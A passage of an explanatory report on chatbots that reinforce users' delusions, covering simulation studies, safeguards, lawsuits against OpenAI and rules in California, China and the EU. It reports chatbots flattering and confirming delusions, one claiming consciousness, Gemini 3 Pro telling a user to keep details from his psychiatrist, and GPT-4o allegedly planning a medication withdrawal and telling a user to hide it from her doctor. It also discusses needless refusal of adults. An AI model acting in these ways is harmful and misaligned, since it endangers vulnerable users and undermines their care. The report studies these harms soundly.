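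An earlier study, *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite effect in some models. It tested five models on one long conversation in which a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. GPT-5 wrote the chatbot's replies in September 2025, before the update that OpenAI says raised the model's compliance from 27%. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation.

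The researchers then sent the models up to 16 new messages from Lee, such as one about his plan to stop his psychiatric medication. They sent these messages with no earlier conversation, after the first 50 turns, or after all 116. Human coders, who did not know which model had written each reply, scored risky and protective behaviour from 0 to 3.

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with the full history. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier, and Grok 4.1 Fast was already risky without any history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant had overall risk scores of only 0.26 and 0.12. Both became more protective once the history showed what had been happening to Lee. GPT-5.2's protective score rose from 1.71 with no history to 2.71 after 50 turns.

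The two studies' results may differ because added context makes chatbots safer at first and less safe later. A single strange message could come from a novelist or a philosophy student, but 50 turns of context make the danger obvious. Moore and colleagues started with about 20 messages and added hundreds. At that length, more context may mainly give the model more of the delusion to imitate. Nicholls and colleagues found that Claude's protective score was already a little lower after 116 turns (2.47) than after 50 (2.79). But the studies also used different models and conversations, and either could explain the contrast. Nicholls and colleagues also tested only one invented user and, with few exceptions, collected one reply to each message at each length.

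If the curve is real, limiting memory would protect users of a model like GPT-4o but could make a safer model worse by hiding the history that shows a user is ill. A developer would have to test a memory limit on each model separately.

Some of the difference between models may come from what their makers tested. Nicholls and colleagues report that in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical report published with the model, Anthropic measured how much the model encouraged delusions and claimed a marked improvement. Google's safety documentation for Gemini 3 Pro focused on catastrophic risks instead. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models.

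### Noticing distress is not enough

Developers can also tell a model to assess the user before it replies. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 4,200 simulated 16-turn conversations. Another model played 30 invented people based on real cases. Each person's distress appeared in two matched versions, one with a delusion and one without.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the simulated user's delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% to 61% for four models that anyone can download and run. When asked, these models identified distress almost as well in delusional conversations as in other conversations, but some did not act on it. After the user talked of self-harm or harming others, OLMo 3 suggested outside help in 37.2% of turns in conversations without a delusion and 8.3% in delusional ones.

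This is probably why a simple instruction to assess distress failed when a delusion was present. The instruction cut the odds of a more harmful reply by 64% when there was no delusion, but by only about 3% when there was one (the odds ratio rose from 0.36 to 0.97, a factor of 2.69). Asking the models to look for a delusion and then plan how to respond did make them less likely to confirm it, but they still directed people to help less often than when there was no delusion.

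That remedy depends on spotting the delusion, which some models did badly. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly found a delusion in 62% of the turns that had none, while OLMo 3 missed 80% of the real delusions. Asking a model to summarise the conversation before replying made it less likely to suggest help. Aquilina and colleagues think this may be because the summary repeats the delusion. Stored memories could have the same effect if they record a user's false belief as a fact about him, though this experiment did not test memory.

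Assessing the user throughout a conversation may work better than checking once. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that the user's delusion-related language escalated substantially less when the chatbot adjusted its replies to a continually updated score of that language. According to *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), every reply can look harmless while the user is plainly getting worse, which is a reason to follow the whole conversation. But a score based on language could fall because a user has learned to say less about a belief he still holds.

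### How to disagree with a delusion

When a chatbot detects a delusion, simply telling the user that he is wrong is unlikely to be enough. According to the clinical literature that Aquilina and colleagues cite, psychiatrists question delusions cautiously, because a patient who feels attacked may become defensive and stop trusting them. The usual advice is to take the distress seriously without accepting the belief, and to steer the person towards care. This advice comes from clinicians, who can follow up with their patients, so it may not work as well for chatbots.

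OpenAI's sample reply from October 2025 is blunter. To a user who believes that planes are stealing his thoughts, it first acknowledges that he is frightened, then states, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It then suggests slow breathing and contacting a doctor or a friend. It ends by asking what frightens him most, which keeps him talking to the chatbot.

Contradicting a user's false belief sometimes works. It did when a second chatbot gave Brooks a sceptical answer about his formula, but he already had doubts. It would probably work less well on someone who treats every denial as part of a plot.

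The opposite approach is to argue from inside the delusion. When Lee described his death as an escape from the simulation, Gemini 3 Pro told him that destroying his body would cut his connection to the system. This gave Lee a reason not to kill himself, but only while he believed Gemini's account of an imaginary system. Gemini also advised him not to tell his psychiatrist the details of his "awakening".

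A chatbot that has encouraged a belief for weeks and suddenly rejects it may also seem to betray the user. Nicholls and colleagues were most impressed by replies in which Claude admitted helping to build the delusion, explained why it was stopping and urged Lee to call someone. They acknowledge that nobody has tested how real users would react. Claude's warmth could make its advice easier to accept or deepen the dependence the advice was meant to reduce.

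### The costs of stepping in

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the chatbot's alarm leads to. Suppose missing a crisis is 50 times as bad as needlessly asking a novelist whether his plot is fiction. The chatbot should then ask whenever the chance of a crisis is above one in 51. If missing a crisis is only five times as bad as needlessly frightening a relative, alerting the relative makes sense only when the chance is above one in six.

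Suppose that 0.07% of users are in crisis and a detector catches 80% of them. Asking the question would be justified if the detector wrongly flagged up to 2.8% of everyone else, but sending the alert would be justified only up to 0.28%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company might let software choose a gentler reply and still want trained staff to check before anyone contacts a relative.

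Those checks reduce users' privacy. Software must search conversations that people may think of as confidential, and staff may then review the most painful ones. Even if an alert leaves out the chat, the contact who receives it learns that the user may be thinking of self-harm. That could make matters worse if the contact is unkind or controlling.

Safeguards can also take away support that people value. Some of the Danish patients had turned to chatbots for company. A chatbot that changes the subject or recommends a doctor whenever someone is sad would be less useful to them. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, users complained that the new model was cold.

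A safe chatbot need not be cold. In Aquilina and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were about equally safe, but Claude's replies were more dismissive of the user's feelings (0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2). Human raters agreed poorly about what counted as dismissive, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Have safeguards helped real users?

None of the tests described here followed real users to see whether a safeguard improved their health. OpenAI's October 2025 figures describe chatbot replies, and its announcement of Trusted Contact gives no results. In the replays and simulations, no real person read the new replies.

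The closest evidence comes from trials with ordinary users. One of them, the steering-vector trial, tested a change that developers might well make as a safeguard. Making the chatbot avoid relationships with users had no detectable effect on their emotional health. People who are losing touch with reality may respond differently.

Trusted Contact would be hard to evaluate from ordinary records. People who sign up have someone they trust and are willing to ask for help, so they might do better than other users even if the alerts achieved nothing. For a fairer test, a company could invite randomly chosen users to sign up some months before everyone else, then compare all those it had invited with all those it had not yet invited. Serious crises are rare and many people would decline, so the groups would have to be very large. Break reminders would be easier to test, because a company can switch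 them on for random users without asking anyone to enrol. It could see within weeks whether people spent less time in very long sessions, but it would have to ask them whether they were sleeping better or seeing more of their friends.

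## What do laws and courts require of chatbot makers?

Allan Brooks, the recruiter who spent three weeks believing in his formula, is suing OpenAI in one of seven cases that two legal groups filed in California on 6 November 2025. One of the groups, Tech Justice Law, represents people who survived a delusional disorder but faced involuntary commitment, debt or damage to their professional reputation, as well as families of people who died by suicide. The claims include wrongful death, assisted suicide, negligence and product liability, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative.

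In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve such cases, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. In a coordinated proceeding, one judge handles the questions the cases share. By 1 December there were 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The allegations remain unproven.

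### Is a chatbot a product?

Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable for an injury even if it took reasonable care. Someone harmed by a service usually has to prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and the families reply that its defects lie in design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy before safety. In Florida, OpenAI is defending suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University in which the alleged gunman had used ChatGPT. In *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, Field (2026) summarises the company's argument in those suits as being that ChatGPT isn't a product at all, "much less a defective one".

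Older cases could support either side on whether a chatbot is a product. In 1991, an American appeals court heard a case brought by two people who had picked and eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but said aeronautical charts were different. Other courts had treated those charts as products because pilots use them like a compass. ChatGPT provides text, as a book does, but it also adapts to each user and stores information about them.

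In May 2025, one federal judge allowed most of a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide to proceed. She accepted the product claims only so far as they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. Tech Justice Law describes the ruling more broadly, as treating the company's language model as a product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeal court had reviewed the point, and the ruling does not bind California's courts.

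### What makes a design defective

In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Juries may consider whether a safer alternative was feasible at the time.

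A safer alternative to the April 2025 update to GPT-4o clearly existed, because OpenAI restored the previous version within days. But Brooks's long conversation took place after that reversal. Newer models are weaker evidence, because GPT-5.4's much better results in the replay test by Moore and colleagues show what OpenAI could build by 2026, not what it could have built in 2024. Whether a jury may hear about later improvements also depends partly on whether the chatbot counts as a product. California generally bars plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court held in 1974 that the bar doesn't apply to strict liability.

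In a case from October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan cite OpenAI's own rules as evidence of a feasible alternative. Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February after coming off her seizure medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o designed a schedule that cut her dose from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days, and told her not to mention it at a doctor's appointment. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they argue that OpenAI knew how to build the protection she needed because it had already built one for copyright. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, does not let users override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but gives less authority to its guidance on regulated medical advice.

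The comparison is weak because software can check fairly well whether a reply copies a known text, but whether medical advice is dangerous depends on the patient. A complete ban on medical advice would also block useful answers, and OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. A ban only on giving plans for stopping a prescription drug would block far fewer useful answers. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used a model it has since discontinued.

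### How plaintiffs can prove cause

In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that their claims are more likely true than not. In California, the defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not have been the only one. The medical evidence on whether chatbots can cause psychosis in a healthy person is unsettled, but a plaintiff may not need to prove that they can. Under a long-standing rule, a defendant is responsible for harm to an unusually vulnerable person, and for making an existing condition worse. A company whose chatbot worsened a user's existing condition could therefore be liable, though it would owe damages only for the worsening.

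Statistics alone would rarely be enough. If chatbot use multiplies the risk of an illness by R, the share of cases among users that would not have occurred without it is

(R − 1) / R

This share is more than half only if R is greater than two. Suppose chatbots raised new cases of psychosis from 25 to 26 per 100,000 users a year. That would be a serious harm across a billion users, yet only one new case in 26, or about 4%, would be due to the chatbot. A plaintiff would need evidence about her own case, such as a transcript in which the chatbot introduces the idea she later cannot give up.

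According to the complaint by Wan's parents, a test after her death found her medication at one-fifth of the lowest effective level. This links her death to stopping the medication, though it does not prove that the chatbot led her to stop. People who sue over delusions have no comparable test to link their condition to a conversation. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who also sued in October 2026, allege that ChatGPT manipulated them over several months until they suffered psychosis, as IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports. They will have to show how their condition changed as the conversations went on.

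OpenAI gave its fullest public answer on cause in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. It denied responsibility and argued that his own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times and that he had tried to get around its safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In California, a user's fault generally reduces the damages, and a use that nobody could have foreseen may defeat the claim. The argument that the use was unforeseeable looks weak for long conversations, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can degrade in them. California's AB 316 also stops developers from defending themselves by saying that the AI acted autonomously.

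### Free speech and the duty to warn

The First Amendment to the American constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, including through court-ordered damages. If a chatbot's replies are protected speech, plaintiffs may have to show that the replies fall into a narrow exception, such as incitement. In the Character.AI case, the judge said she was not prepared to call the replies speech at that stage of the case. Tech Justice Law overstates this ruling when it reads it as holding that the replies are not protected because no human intended to express them.

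In one of the Florida shooting suits, a woman whose husband died in the attack argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Plaintiffs generally try to separate a chatbot's design from its content, for example by challenging a decision to reward thumbs-up ratings and not any particular sentence the chatbot wrote. But the jury would still learn about the harm through what the chatbot said, and it is hard to describe sycophancy without saying what the chatbot should have disagreed with.

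OpenAI also argues that it could not have known what the Florida gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In November it asked the court to dismiss the amended suits as well (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026). In separate suits over a mass shooting in Canada, it told a California federal court that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to report a patient's credible threats (Field, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, 2026).

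A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge such threats, which supports OpenAI's position. But OpenAI already runs software that flags conversations about self-harm, and its staff review some of them. A company that looks for danger will find it harder to claim later that it did not know, so if courts based liability only on what a company knew, they would reward companies that never looked. A duty to take reasonable steps to detect danger would avoid that incentive, though it would reduce users' privacy somewhat.

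### What the states demand

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states, wrote to companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, xAI, Character.AI and Replika about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. The phrase describes what the chatbots write and doesn't imply that users have delusions. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, the attorneys general cited at least six deaths and demanded stronger safeguards, safety testing and protection for children. Such a letter creates no new legal duty, but it can make it harder for a company to claim ignorance later.

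In June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on behalf of a 42-state coalition. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that the subpoena covers sycophancy and how OpenAI keeps users engaged. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). The states could obtain internal A/B tests that researchers have never seen, but they would not have to publish them.

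In the same month, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed, each suing in its own courts. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

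The states mainly allege that OpenAI misled the public by presenting ChatGPT as safe. They say the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached users to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Some claims vary by state. For example, Montana relies partly on privacy law, and Iowa has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents.

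Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which relays Reuters, says the states accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. They want civil penalties, damages and orders to change how ChatGPT works. According to Reuters, they also want to bar OpenAI from building self-improving AI unless the company can make sure that such systems act in line with human values. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* attributes a similar demand to Arkansas alone.

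To win a penalty over misleading claims, a state generally has to show that the claims were likely to mislead people, but not that ChatGPT made a particular person ill. Proving that is the hardest part of a private suit. The state would still have to prove causation for the nuisance claim and for any damages for harm to health.

OpenAI responds that it has built age-specific protections, parental controls and break reminders, and that rules should apply to the whole industry instead of one company. It also says that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. An average gives little information about the heaviest users. If ten teenagers in 1,000 used ChatGPT for five hours a day and the rest for 11 minutes, the average would still be about 14 minutes.

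These cases may settle before any court rules on harm. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims from nearly every state over social media. OpenAI could likewise agree to change ChatGPT without a court deciding whether the chatbot had made anyone ill.

### Three kinds of rule

California, China and the European Union have written rules that apply before anyone sues. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires specific notices and a plan for responding to suicidal users. China's rules on human-like AI services require companies to watch for signs that users are becoming dependent and to intervene. The EU bans harmful manipulation and separately requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess their models' risks. These duties add to the labelling rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act.

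The table's entries for China follow the draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025, and the final text may differ in detail.

| | California's SB 243 | China's rules | EU ban on manipulation | EU duties for large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose chatbots | Probably | If they offer emotional interaction | Yes | If the model is powerful enough |
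| Gradual harm | Hardly | Yes | Yes, if it leads to a harmful decision | If the risk is large-scale |
| In force since | January 2026 | July 2026 | February 2025 | August 2025 |

SB 243 applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The law probably covers ChatGPT, because it remembers users and many treat it as a friend, but a court could disagree. An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also maintain a published protocol for preventing suicidal content, which includes referring users to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000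 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

China's draft would regulate conversations more closely. It would require providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, to intervene when they see extreme emotion or addiction, and to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user explicitly talks of suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation. Companies also could not design their services with the goal of replacing users' social lives or making users dependent.

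The EU's ban covers AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour. The technique must seriously impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. The company need not have intended the harm. A related ban protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or social or economic situation. The Act's preamble says that harm may accumulate over time. It is less clear whether sycophancy counts as "purposefully manipulative" if it emerged from training on ratings and nobody chose it.

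The EU AI Act requires makers of models that pose systemic risk to test them, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. A voluntary code for these makers lists harmful manipulation as a risk to assess, but describes it mainly as influence on large populations or important decision-makers. A company could assess this risk thoroughly and still overlook long private conversations with people who are becoming ill.

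None of these rules applied to Brooks, but they would have treated his three weeks with ChatGPT very differently. SB 243 would have required almost nothing of the company, because he was an adult, knew that ChatGPT was an AI and, in the published accounts, was not asking about suicide. China's draft could have required up to 150 reminders over his 300 hours, and would have required the company to step in if it recognised his dependence. Under the EU's ban, he would have had to show that ChatGPT's reassurance was a manipulative technique and that it led him to harmful decisions, such as neglecting his work to warn security agencies.

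No penalty or judgment under any of these rules appears in coverage of the 2026 lawsuits. That is weak evidence that nobody has enforced them, because those suits rest on other laws and regulators sometimes act without publicity. The European Commission could not impose fines under the duties for large models until August 2026. Regulators have already applied older laws to companion chatbots. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million for breaches of privacy law, which included having no effective age checks.

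### Objections to the rules

Critics of such laws worry that a government able to forbid harmful validation will also decide which beliefs are harmful. China's draft gives them some reason to worry, because it lists emotional manipulation alongside content that damages the nation's honour. Supporters can answer that a law can impose many useful duties, such as break reminders, testing in long conversations or outside audits, without specifying what a chatbot may say about religion or politics. But a rule against endorsing delusions would still require someone to define what counts as a delusion.

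The Chinese approach raises a harder privacy problem than the Californian one. A company cannot assess a user's dependence without analysing their conversations, and in China it may have to share data with the state. California's SB 243 mostly relies on messages the chatbot already processes, and the annual reports it requires must not identify users. But its protection for minors applies only when a company knows that a user is a minor, so a company can either check everyone's age or avoid learning it. A law could require companies to delete the results of age checks, though users would have to trust them to comply.

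Strict rules may also take away support. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said the bill could lead to a total ban on minors using companion chatbots. Its supporters thought a company that could not meet the standard should not offer them to children.

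Liability also gives companies a reason to refuse adults too often. A company may have to pay for a death that its chatbot contributed to, but nobody sues when it turns away a lonely person who would have felt better for talking. California's test for defective design partly corrects for this, because a jury must weigh a design's benefits as well as its risks. The jury would need evidence of those benefits, however, and trials of chatbots have so far found few that last.
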